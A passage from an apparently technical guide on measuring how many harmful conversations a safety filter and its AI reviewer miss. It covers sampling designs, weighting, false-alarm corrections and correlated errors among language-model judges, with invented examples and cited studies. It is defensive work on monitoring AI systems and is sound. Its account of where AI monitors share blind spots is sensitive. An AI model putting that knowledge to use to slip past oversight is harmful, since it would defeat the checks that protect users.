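That threshold may suit a common topic, but in the invented example an elusion rate of 5 percent would mean 490,000 missed harmful conversations. The team should derive the threshold from the recall it wants. If the filter passes 4,000 harmful conversations, 90 percent recall allows at most 444 misses, an elusion rate of 0.0045 percent. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 66,000 labels, even if none of the sampled conversations were harmful.

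Repeating the test until it passes creates another bias. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes teams that test a sample of unreviewed documents and, if it fails, add the sample to the training data, resume the review and test again later. Some teams accept the result as soon as a sample contains nothing relevant, which makes the process more likely to stop on a lucky sample. In the invented example, the filter has a 36 percent chance of passing one such test with 10,000 labels and a 74 percent chance of passing at least one of three, even if the retraining improves nothing. A team that plans up to three tests can keep its overall risk of a false pass at 5 percent by replacing the 3 in the rule of three with 4.1.

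### How many labels recall needs

When a team samples evenly from a whole collection, the variance of its recall estimate, as Marchant and Rubinstein show, is approximately

R(1 − R) / (N × prevalence),

where R is the true recall and N is the number of labels. The bottom of the fraction is the number of harmful records that the sample can be expected to contain. Harmless records don't help, because recall is a share of the harmful ones.

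Suppose the team wants a standard error of 0.02 when recall is 0.8, so that its estimate will usually fall between 0.76 and 0.84. It needs 400 harmful records (0.16 / 0.0004). At a prevalence of 0.05 percent, finding them takes 800,000 labels. Estimating an accuracy of 0.8 with the same standard error would take only 400 labels, because every labelled record counts towards accuracy.

The team can do somewhat better by sampling only the discarded records, since the reviewer has already labelled the rest. The only uncertainty is then in the number of missed cases, and

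standard error of recall ≈ R(1 − R) × relative standard error of the missed count.

To estimate a recall of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.02, the team needs to estimate the number of missed harmful records with a relative standard error of 12.5 percent. This requires a sample containing about 64 harmful records, so the team would have to label 627,000 discarded records, three times as many as the reviewer reads in the whole search.

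A very good filter is easier to check than a mediocre one because a rough count of missed cases is good enough, as long as it is not off by a factor of ten. Under the formula, a count that is off by half makes an estimated recall near 0.80 wrong by about eight percentage points, but one near 0.98 wrong by only about one.

### Sampling by filter score

The filter has already scored every discarded record, and harmful records should be more common just below the threshold than at the bottom of the ranking. The team therefore uses stratified sampling. It divides the discarded records by score into bands, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It then multiplies the share of harmful records in each sample by the size of the band and adds up the results to estimate how many harmful records the filter discarded.

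| Invented example: score band | Discarded conversations | Harmful | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 300,000 | 700 | 1 in 429 |
| Middle | 1,500,000 | 200 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Low | 8,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 80,000 |

The gain depends on how the team divides its labels among the bands. The standard error is smallest when each band's share of the labels is proportional to

number of records in the band × √(p(1 − p)),

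where p is the band's harmful share. This rule is called optimal or Neyman allocation. For rare harm, the expression is close to the square root of the number of records times the number of harmful ones, which comes to about 14,500, 17,300 and 28,300 for the three bands.

| Division of 10,000 labels | High | Middle | Low | Standard error of the missed count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to band size | 306 | 1,531 | 8,163 | 990 |
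| Mostly to the high band | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 967 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 627 |
| Optimal | 2,411 | 2,882 | 4,706 | 601 |

Dividing the labels between the bands in proportion to size does no better than drawing 10,000 conversations at random from the whole pile. Concentrating the labels in the high band does only slightly better, because the few left for the low band give a very imprecise estimate of its total. The optimal division cuts the standard error from about 990 to about 600. The standard error of recall falls from 0.16 to 0.10, which is still large. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 231,000 labels.

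Almost half of the remaining variance comes from the low band, although it holds only a tenth of the missed cases. A harmful conversation in the low-band sample would stand for 1,700 others, compared with 124 in the high band, but about 94 percent of the time the low-band sample will contain none. In nearly two-thirds of audits, every harmful conversation found will come from the high band, and the estimate will typically be around 700 missed cases instead of the actual 1,000. The method is still right on average because an occasional find in the low band pushes the estimate far too high.

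A team that finds several harmful conversations in the high band and none below it may feel confident, partly because the usual formula gives the lower bands a standard error of zero. By the rule of three, however, 4,706 harmless labels in the low band are consistent with as many as 5,100 missed conversations there. If a plain random sample of 10,000 contained nothing harmful, the upper limit would be only 2,940 for the whole pile. The optimal division therefore works well for estimating the likely number of missed cases but poorly for showing that the worst case is tolerable, which requires putting most of the labels in the low band.

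The team also has to decide how to divide its labels among the bands before it knows each band's rate of harmful records. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, suggest labelling a small pilot sample from each band and using the results to divide the remaining labels. They add one imaginary harmful record and one imaginary harmless record to each pilot, so that no band gets an estimated rate of zero and therefore no further labels.

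This works when harm is fairly common. In the invented example, a pilot of 100 labels per band would find no harmful conversations about four times in five. The imaginary records would then make all three bands look equally harmful, and the formula would divide the labels in proportion to band size, with no benefit. Dividing the labels equally among the bands needs no pilot and comes close to the best result here. Labels from earlier audits of the same filter would be a better guide than a small pilot.

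The benefit of stratifying is clear when the class is common. The Reserve Bank of Australia keeps notes on about 22,000 interviews with businesses and uses a language model to find the paragraphs about wages. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) faced the problem that only about 7 percent of paragraphs score above 0.9, so a random sample of 600 would include about 42 of them. They simulated 400,000 paragraphs and compared two ways of choosing 600 to label, repeating each 1,000 times. The recall estimates had a standard deviation of 0.034 with purely random samples and 0.014 with 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. (Their table calls these figures variances, but 0.034 is about the standard deviation expected with about 42 relevant paragraphs in a sample and a recall of 0.95.) A random sample would need about six times as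 many labels to be as precise as the stratified one.

An audit of 250 discarded records can leave a wide range of plausible error rates, even when the sample is stratified. *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026) used a filter to find passages about the workforce in company calls. Its author classified 250 passages that the filter had excluded, sampled by score band, and weighted the results to represent all the excluded passages. The plausible range for the share wrongly excluded was 1.3 to 8.8 percent.

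### Recall under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia argue that regulators should read this as precision and recall. Literal accuracy can hide both low precision, which means that a platform removes lawful speech, and low recall, which means that it leaves up content it should remove.

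They showed this with a deliberately crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten words. They ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9 percent were toxic according to human labels. The filter's recall was only 33 percent, but its accuracy was nearly 95 percent, so a platform free to choose its own measure could report accuracy instead.

Because every comment already had a label, Wei and colleagues could test how many labels an auditor would have needed. Of the comments the filter left up, 4.1 percent were toxic. They aimed to estimate this share to within a fifth of its value, which would put recall between 28.9 and 37.9 percent. Stratifying the sample by a small language model's scores cut the number of labels needed by up to half compared with random sampling. Dividing the scores into bands with equal numbers of comments worked better than dividing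 them into bands of equal width. Adding more bands helped until the pilot samples used too many labels.

The number of labels needed rises steeply as the harm gets rarer. With random sampling, estimating the harm's prevalence to within a fifth of its true value takes about 1,500 labels when the prevalence is 5.9 percent, 9,500 when it is 1 percent and 96,000 when it is 0.1 percent. For the discarded conversations in the invented example, it would take about 940,000.

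Wei and colleagues then estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. For each community, they labelled 50 visible comments from each of eight score bands.

| Community | Personal attacks among visible comments | Estimated recall | Labels needed, random | Labels needed, stratified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/politics | 7.0% | 9.9% | 1,401 | 1,033 |
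| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 12.9% | 2,142 | 1,425 |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 15.0% | 2,455 | 2,078 |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 18.2% | 2,567 | 1,488 |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 40.7% | 3,556 | 2,477 |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 83.6% | 7,591 | 5,027 |

The last two columns give the number of labels needed to estimate the share of attacks to within a fifth. Stratifying reduced that number by 15 to 42 percent, even though the classifier used to set the bands was trained on data from a different community.

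The recall figures are upper limits because Wei and colleagues could not read most of the removed comments and so counted every removal as a personal attack. This probably inflates the figure for r/legaladvice most, since its moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. The figures also combine removals by people and by software, while the Act calls only for figures on software. The low figures are still informative because, if the sample is representative, r/politics left up at least nine in ten personal attacks.

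### Weighting each record by its chance of selection

A record's inclusion probability is the chance that the audit selects it. If this probability varies between records, the team has to correct for the variation. The standard correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each harmful record in the sample by 1 divided by its inclusion probability and sums the weights. A harmful record with a 1 in 124 chance of selection therefore counts as 124 records. Stratified sampling gives every record in a band the same probability, while importance sampling can give each record its own, usually higher for records with higher scores.

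Leaving out the weights can change the answer considerably. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a literature review in which an automatic rule included 1,870 records and excluded 840. A reference rater checked 120 from each pile without knowing the rule's decisions. The published figures imply that 75 of the included records and 11 of the excluded ones were truly eligible. Calculated directly from the sample, recall is 75 / 86, or 87.2 percent. But an included record in the sample stands for 15.6 records and an excluded one for only 7, so the weighted calculation is

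(75 × 15.6) / (75 × 15.6 + 11 × 7) = 93.8 percent.

The unweighted figure was too low because the audit had sampled the excluded pile more heavily. The rule discarded an estimated 77 eligible records.

Some records can have an inclusion probability of 1. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) describes a reduced test set for detecting money laundering. Because the full dataset was already labelled, the test set could keep every illicit transaction and weight a sample of the legitimate ones. This makes recall exact, but precision has to be estimated. A safety team can similarly keep every record its reviewer has labelled and sample the discarded ones, but it then has to estimate recall. Both methods weight the counts first and then divide one weighted total by another.

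Every record must have a nonzero inclusion probability. Suppose the team in the invented example never samples the low band because its scores are so low. With enough labels from the other two bands, the team will estimate 900 missed conversations and a recall of 0.82, close to the true 0.80. But it would get the same estimates if the low band contained 5,000 harmful conversations, and more labels from the other two bands would not reveal the error. Records can also end up with zero probability by accident, for example if the audit skips those that are too long for the reviewer or in a language that nobody on the team reads. The team should count those records and report them separately.

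Very small selection probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If a record with a one-in-a-million chance of selection is drawn and found harmful, it adds a million to the estimate. Drawing a tenth of the sample uniformly from the whole pile, as Kang and colleagues did when setting thresholds, prevents jumps that large. With 10,000 labels in the invented example, it limits the weight of any one conversation to about 9,800, although a single harmful conversation with that weight would still lower the estimated recall to 0.29 or less.

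### Changing the probabilities as labels arrive

Fixed probabilities are only as good as the scores behind them. Marchant and Rubinstein developed an adaptive version that learns from the labels.

1. Start with the filter's scores as a guess at how likely each record is to be harmful.
2. Use the guesses to give each record a selection probability, favouring records whose labels should do most to reduce the error in the target measure. Keep every relevant probability above zero.
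3. Draw a small batch and label it.
4. Store each label with a weight, which is the record's chance under even sampling divided by its chance in that batch.
5. Update the guesses using the new labels, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

The estimate uses the weighted labels from every batch. Each weight is based on the probabilities used to draw that record, so changing the probabilities later does not bias the estimate in large samples.

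Marchant and Rubinstein tested this on seven datasets, with F1 as the main target. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest or joint-lowest error on six. On one dataset, where about 1 in 1,000 pairs of product records described the same product, plain random sampling and stratified sampling both had at least ten times the error of the methods that sampled likely matches more often. Their stratified method divided labels among strata in proportion to size, so its poor result fits the arithmetic above. Adapting the sampling added little where the classifier's scores were already accurate, and plain random sampling was competitive where the classes were nearly balanced.

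Adaptive sampling requires the reviewer to work in batches, with a recalculation after each one. For teams that have to send all their records for labelling at once, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, propose fixed strata with importance sampling inside each one. They divide the labels in proportion to the size of each stratum because, they argue, estimating the variances for an optimal division would take a lot of labelling.

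Tests on six datasets measured how much each method reduced squared error relative to random sampling, with values above 1 indicating an improvement. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random (0.92) because the scores were a poor guide to the classifier's mistakes, but combining it with stratification was better (1.65). On images of handwritten digits with 80 labels, importance sampling alone did better than the combination (3.44 compared with 2.20). Stratification therefore helps partly by protecting against bad scores, but it makes the estimate less accurate when the scores are good.

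The classifiers' error rates in these tests ranged from 0.44 to 19 percent, far above the 0.01 percent elusion rate in the invented example. Like active learning, these methods can miss an entire group of harmful records that score as low as ordinary ones, although the weights keep the estimate right on average.

If every relevant record had some chance of being selected, the team can reuse the stored weights and the same labels to estimate recall for a particular language, length or kind of harm. These estimates will be much less precise than the overall one, because each uses only some of the harmful records in the sample.

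### The audit of the Claude.ai screener

Sharma and colleagues did not need sampling weights to test their screener, because Opus 4.5 rated all 5,000 feedback conversations, including the 78.4 percent that the screener excluded.

The screener excluded 11.70 percent of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential, Sharma and colleagues' term for the distortions they were looking for. It excluded 9.01 percent of those with a moderate or severe aggravating condition, such as dependence on the assistant, and larger shares of the mild cases. Some of these exclusions may have been intentional, because the screener was also supposed to drop conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, and Opus's ratings may have included them. An audit should apply the same exclusions to its reference labels as to the filter, or it will count deliberate exclusions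 as misses.

Feedback conversations gave the audit more cases, because moderate and severe ratings appear to be more common there, but their mix differs from that of the main search. Opus could instead have rated a random sample of 5,000 of the 1,389,164 conversations that the screener discarded. For the most common severe pattern, of which the search found about 1,140 cases, such a sample might well have contained none. The rule of three would then have allowed for up to about 830 missed cases, so recall for that pattern could have been as low as 0.58. This estimate is much less precise, but it applies to the conversations discarded in the main search. The sample would also have been more informative about moderate cases, which are more common. A team with the budget for both could compare screeners on feedback data and use a random sample of discarded records to look for a major failure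 in the main search.

### Finding the stage that loses the cases

When a cascade has several filters, the team cannot tell from overall recall alone which filter to fix. Wu and Liu (2026), in *Operationalizing Linguistic Methods through Prompt-Engineering Skills*, traced 4,199 entries from a dictionary of new Chinese words through a system meant to find such words on the web.

| Stage | Entries reaching it | Entries lost | Stage recall |
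| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the most frequent character sequences | 4,199 | 2,455 | 0.415 |
| Remove old words and weak combinations | 1,744 | 518 | 0.703 |
| Language model checks word structure | 1,226 | 28 | 0.977 |
| Rules remove fragments | 1,198 | 24 | 0.980 |
| Language model decides whether the word is new | 1,174 | 470 | 0.600 |

The recalls of the five stages multiply to 0.168, so the system found about one entry in six. Wu and Liu identify the first and last stages as the bottlenecks because together they account for 83.7 percent of the losses. But the second stage, though its recall was higher than the last stage's, lost slightly more entries because more entries reached it.

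A perfect first stage would raise overall recall to about 0.40, if the later stages treated the recovered words like the others, while a perfect last stage would raise it only to 0.28. Some of the entries the first stage missed were lost because it was designed to consider only sequences of two to four characters, and 191 entries were shorter or longer than that.

A safety team rarely has a list of known cases, but it can log which stage discarded each record and treat each stage's discards as a separate stratum. This gives separate elusion rates for, say, a keyword list and a classifier. The team can add the estimated losses to estimate overall recall, or examine them separately to see which filter needs attention.

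The sample also needs a stratum of records that the reviewer rejected, because an elusion test covers only records that never reached the reviewer. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an executive at a legal technology company who has advised plaintiffs on document searches, describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion sample in that study contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100 percent recall. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the system had handled each document, and recall came out at 64 percent. The software had shown the relevant documents that were missed to human reviewers, who had wrongly rejected them.

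Some courts now require samples of both reviewed and unreviewed documents. The model was a 2018 order in a chicken price-fixing case, which required a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. According to ACEDS, judges in later cases about Uber and about insulin prices rejected proposals to rely on an elusion sample alone.

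In the invented example, the reviewer rejects about 196,000 of the conversations it receives, and 400 of those are harmful. A random 10,000 of these rejections would contain about 20 harmful conversations, while 10,000 from the filter's discards would contain one. The reviewer's misses can therefore be estimated from a much smaller sample than the filter's, but only with a judge that can recognise the harm the reviewer overlooked.

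## Allowing for a reviewer that also makes mistakes

The audits described so far relied on correct labels. When only one discarded conversation in 9,800 is harmful, few teams can pay people to read a large enough sample, so the reviewer, a strong model, labels it instead. The audit then measures how often the filter agrees with the reviewer. As in the test of the Claude.ai screener, a harmful conversation that both overlook does not count as a miss.

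Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, showed the effect by grading language models on exam questions, using another model's answers instead of the answer key. Each judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A first-stage filter is usually less accurate than the reviewer, so its estimated recall may be too high for the same reason. The reviewer's false alarms lower the estimate, and when harm is rare they can lower it by much more than shared mistakes raise it.

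### False alarms among the discarded records

Suppose the team in the invented example draws 100,000 of its 9,800,000 discarded conversations at random. About 10 are harmful. Assume for now that the reviewer recognises all 10, but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless conversations, which adds about 100 flags. Each sampled conversation stands for 98 discarded ones. If the team treats all 110 flags as correct, it will estimate about 10,800 missed cases and a filter recall of 4,000 / 14,800, or 0.27, when the true figures are 1,000 and 0.80.

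The same error rate has little effect on the reviewer's precision among the conversations that the filter passed. There the reviewer confirms 3,600 harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 196 harmless ones, so 95 percent of its flags are correct, compared with only 9 percent among the discarded conversations. A team that checks precision only on passed conversations, where checking is easiest, will miss the problem.

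### Correcting the rate with a formula

If the team knows how often the reviewer errs, it can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. Flags come from two sources:

flagged rate = reviewer's recall × harmful share + false-alarm rate × harmless share.

Solving for the harmful share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

harmful share = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (reviewer's recall − false-alarm rate).

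*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for evaluations graded by language models, together with a confidence interval and a plan for dividing up the human labels that measure the judge's errors. In the invented example, the correction gives the right answer if the team knows the exact error rates: (0.0011 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001) is about 0.0001, or about 980 missed cases.

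The trouble is that the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. A tiny mistake about the false-alarm rate changes the answer completely.

| False-alarm rate the team assumes (invented example) | Missed cases after correction | Filter recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08% | 2,940 | 0.58 |
| 0.09% | 1,960 | 0.67 |
| 0.10% (true rate) | 980 | 0.80 |
| 0.11% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.12% | −980 | impossible |

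To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 100,000 harmless conversations. If they could do that, they could label the audit sample themselves and would not need the correction.

Chance alone also causes large errors. Even if the false-alarm rate is known exactly, the number of flags in a sample of 100,000 will usually fall between about 90 and 130, which corresponds to anywhere from zero to 3,000 missed cases. About 15 percent of the time, the corrected figure is negative.

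This happens in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the formula to rates of invented recommendations. For one catalogue of films, the false-alarm rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. In a check on 164 pairs, the model found 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94, a false-alarm rate of 3.2 percent. The paper therefore sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the model flags less than 3.2 percent of pairs. But with only 3 errors in 94, the true false-alarm rate could be from under 1 percent to about 9 percent, so a corrected rate of zero is weak evidence that no pairs are similar.

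Published false-alarm rates need the same caution as published recall figures. Hu's *Safety-Flag* tested language models as content moderators on seven safety benchmarks with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the harmless items and missed 19.4 percent of the harmful ones. If a team's reviewer had flagged only 0.11 percent of the sample, putting 9.7 percent into the formula would give a large negative number of missed cases.

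Using the same error rates for two groups can reverse a comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' accuracy on biology questions using judges that were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Before correcting, Fiedler therefore advises checking the formula's denominator, because the variance of the result grows with 1 divided by its square, and checking whether the denominator is stable across the groups being compared. In the invented example the denominator is almost 1, so it passes the first check, but the result is still unstable, entirely because harm is rare.

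The formula also fails when the reviewer flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check passed every conversation, but human review confirmed 23 separate defects. When the flagged rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative, regardless of the check's error rates.

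### Having people check what the reviewer flags

When harm is rare, a much simpler remedy is to have a person read every conversation the reviewer flagged, which here is 110 of the 100,000 sampled. About 10 turn out to be harmful, which gives an estimate of 980 missed cases without any assumption about the false-alarm rate. The plausible range is about 470 to 1,800 missed cases, which puts the filter's recall between 0.69 and 0.89. Even with the exact false-alarm rate, the formula gave a recall range of 0.57 to 1.00.

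The people doing this should not know what the model decided, as in the *HealthBench-Psych* check. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* notes that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which draws labellers towards that verdict. Mixing the 110 flagged conversations with a few hundred unflagged ones, in random order and without verdicts, makes the model's decisions harder to guess.

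People also raise false alarms. If a person who labelled all 100,000 conversations made as many mistakes as the reviewer, the estimate would be just as wrong, so even in a fully human audit a second person should read every conversation marked harmful. This second reading can only lower the count, because it doesn't catch harmful conversations that nobody flagged.

### When the reviewer misses what the filter missed

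So far we have assumed that the reviewer recognises every harmful conversation in the sample. Suppose instead that it recognises 94 percent of overt cases and 14 percent of subtle ones.

| Invented example | Overt | Subtle | Recognised by the reviewer | Reviewer's recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, passed by the filter | 3,800 | 200 | 3,572 + 28 = 3,600 | 0.90 |
| Harmful, discarded by the filter | 200 | 800 | 188 + 112 = 300 | 0.30 |

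Both rows describe the same reviewer. Its recall is 0.90 on the passed conversations and 0.30 on the discarded ones because the filter has put the difficult cases in the discarded group. A large audit would therefore find about 300 missed cases instead of 1,000 and estimate the filter's recall as 4,000 / 4,300, or 0.93. Having people check the flagged conversations does not help, since all 300 are real. Dividing by the reviewer's recall on passed conversations gives 333 missed cases (300 / 0.90), which lowers the estimate only to 0.92.

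The 700 cases that both the filter and the reviewer overlook are shared misses. To find out how common they are, people have to read some of the discarded conversations that the reviewer did not flag. Almost all of these conversations are harmless, so the most productive place to look is among the kinds of harm that the reviewer is known to handle badly. Planted cases can measure how well the reviewer handles each kind, within the limits described earlier.

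Safety models tend to be weak in the same areas. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that on rules drawn from Instagram's policies, the guard models it tested had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. An average that low means most of the models did poorly, so an audit of one by another would probably miss many cases of misrepresentation.

Some misses come from the reviewer's instructions and are easy to fix. In the ordering agent's logs, the model judging the agent noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that 114 of these notes described problems with the order confirmation or the shopping cart. The judge had filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice because the scoring form offered only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation). The automated check never read those scores. A team whose reviewer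 appears to miss a kind of harm should read the reviewer's written explanations before replacing it.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using a different model to label the audit sample helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

Kim and colleagues measured this on two public leaderboards, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on the first and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the second. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. This happened 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. In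 a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

Choosing the same wrong answer matters less when there are only two answers. If two reviewers both misjudge a harmful record, they have necessarily both called it harmless. The useful measure is how often they are wrong on the same records. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built one that allows for the agreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no decisions it reduces to

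similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they would agree on 82 percent of records (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. But the Llama model did better when the same questions were multiple-choice,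 getting 51 percent right against the smaller Qwen model's 41.

These models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs from a general benchmark and 300 from a safety dataset. The correlation between their errors was 0.56 on the first set and 0.60 on the second, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When one of the three was wrong on the general benchmark, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected by chance. On the safety dataset, the figure was 72 percent, 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. Part of the overlap arises because some questions are hard for every leading model, but some overlap remained after allowing for this.

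A panel of such models is worth fewer votes than it has members. The usual formula is

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation),

where k is the number of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference label. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops.

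| Judges | Average error correlation | Independent votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three leading models, general benchmark (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three leading models, safety data (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9 percent of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 items. More prompts for the same model add little, since in *SynthAVE* errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34).

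Weaker models can give a more useful second opinion. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open ones on the general benchmark, and 0.17 on the safety data. The small models were also wrong about a third of the time, so they are better suited to disagreement sampling than to overruling the reviewer. None of these tests involved searching for rare harm, so the correlation in a real search could be higher or lower.

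### Estimating the total from two filters' overlap

Biologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Capture-recapture applies the same idea to two searches:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both.

Capture-recapture appeals to safety teams because it needs no random sample of the discarded records, but it can overestimate a filter's recall. In the invented example, there are 5,000 harmful conversations. The first filter finds 4,000 of them, so its recall is 0.80. A second filter finds 3,500, and 3,200 are in both lists. The formula estimates the total as 4,000 × 3,500 / 3,200, or 4,375, which would put the first filter's recall at 0.91. The two filters together found 4,300, so the formula gives 75 still missing, when the real number is 700.

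The formula assumes that a case missed by one filter is no harder for the other to find. If the two filters were independent, the second, which finds 70 percent of all harmful conversations, would also find 70 percent of the 4,000 that the first filter found, an overlap of 2,800. The actual overlap is larger because both filters find the easy cases. The formula divides by the overlap, so this positive dependence makes the estimated total too low and the estimated recall too high.

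| Correlation between the filters' misses (invented example) | Found by both | Estimated total | Apparent recall of the first filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,800 | 5,000 | 0.80 |
| 0.07 | 2,864 | 4,888 | 0.82 |
| 0.44 (the case above) | 3,200 | 4,375 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 3,350 | 4,179 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.44 is not extreme. Hossain and colleagues measured an average of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, though across all their test items, not just harmful ones.

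Splitting the cases by kind can remove much of the bias. If the second filter's 3,500 finds are 3,333 overt cases and 167 subtle ones, and both filters found 3,167 of the overt cases and 33 of the subtle ones, applying the formula to each kind separately gives 4,000 overt cases and about 1,010 subtle ones. This is almost exactly right because the filters in this example are independent within each kind. The subtle estimate rests on only 33 shared cases, so it could easily be off by a quarter. The team also has to know which kinds to separate, and the total leaves out any kind of harm that neither filter ever finds.

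Dependence can also be negative. If one filter targets explicit requests and the other targets subtle manipulation, the overlap will be small and the estimated total will be too high. Unchecked false alarms have a similar effect when they appear in only one list. But with two general-purpose filters and confirmed cases, positive dependence is more likely, so the apparent recall is best read as an upper limit. A result of 0.50 would then be solid evidence that the filter is poor, but a result of 0.91 would not show that it is good.

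### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a model to label a large number of records and people to label a small random sample of the same collection. The human sample shows how far the model's average is off, and the team adjusts for the difference:

harmful share = model's flagged share + (human share − model's share in the human sample).

In the invented example, the reviewer flags 1.9 percent of the 200,000 passed conversations. People label a random 2,000 of these and find 40 harmful, while the reviewer flagged 38 of the same 2,000. Adding the difference of 0.1 percentage points to the reviewer's 1.9 percent gives an estimate of 2.0 percent, which is correct. The human labels alone would give the same estimate, but with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points instead of the 0.12 from prediction-powered inference (PPI).

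PPI requires no separate estimate of the reviewer's recall or false-alarm rate, unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction. It is right on average even if the reviewer and the filter miss many of the same records, because people also label records that the reviewer did not flag. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found PPI more precise than Rogan–Gladen across a wide range of simulated settings.

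But PPI does not always beat human labels alone. Chen and colleagues give its variance, and when model labels are plentiful and harm is rare, PPI does better only if the model makes fewer mistakes than there are true cases. Among the passed conversations, the model makes about 600 mistakes and there are 4,000 true cases. Among 100,000 discarded conversations, it makes 100 mistakes and there are 10 true cases, so the standard error of plain PPI is about three times that of human labels alone.

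A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the model's labels by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, before making the adjustment. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. For rare harm, the variance formula from Chen and colleagues simplifies to a handy rule:

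share of human labels saved ≈ model's recall × model's precision.

| Invented example | Recall × precision | Human labels saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed conversations | 0.90 × 0.95 | 85% |
| Discarded, reviewer recognises all harm | 1.00 × 0.09 | 9% |
| Discarded, reviewer recognises 30% | 0.30 × 0.03 | 1% |

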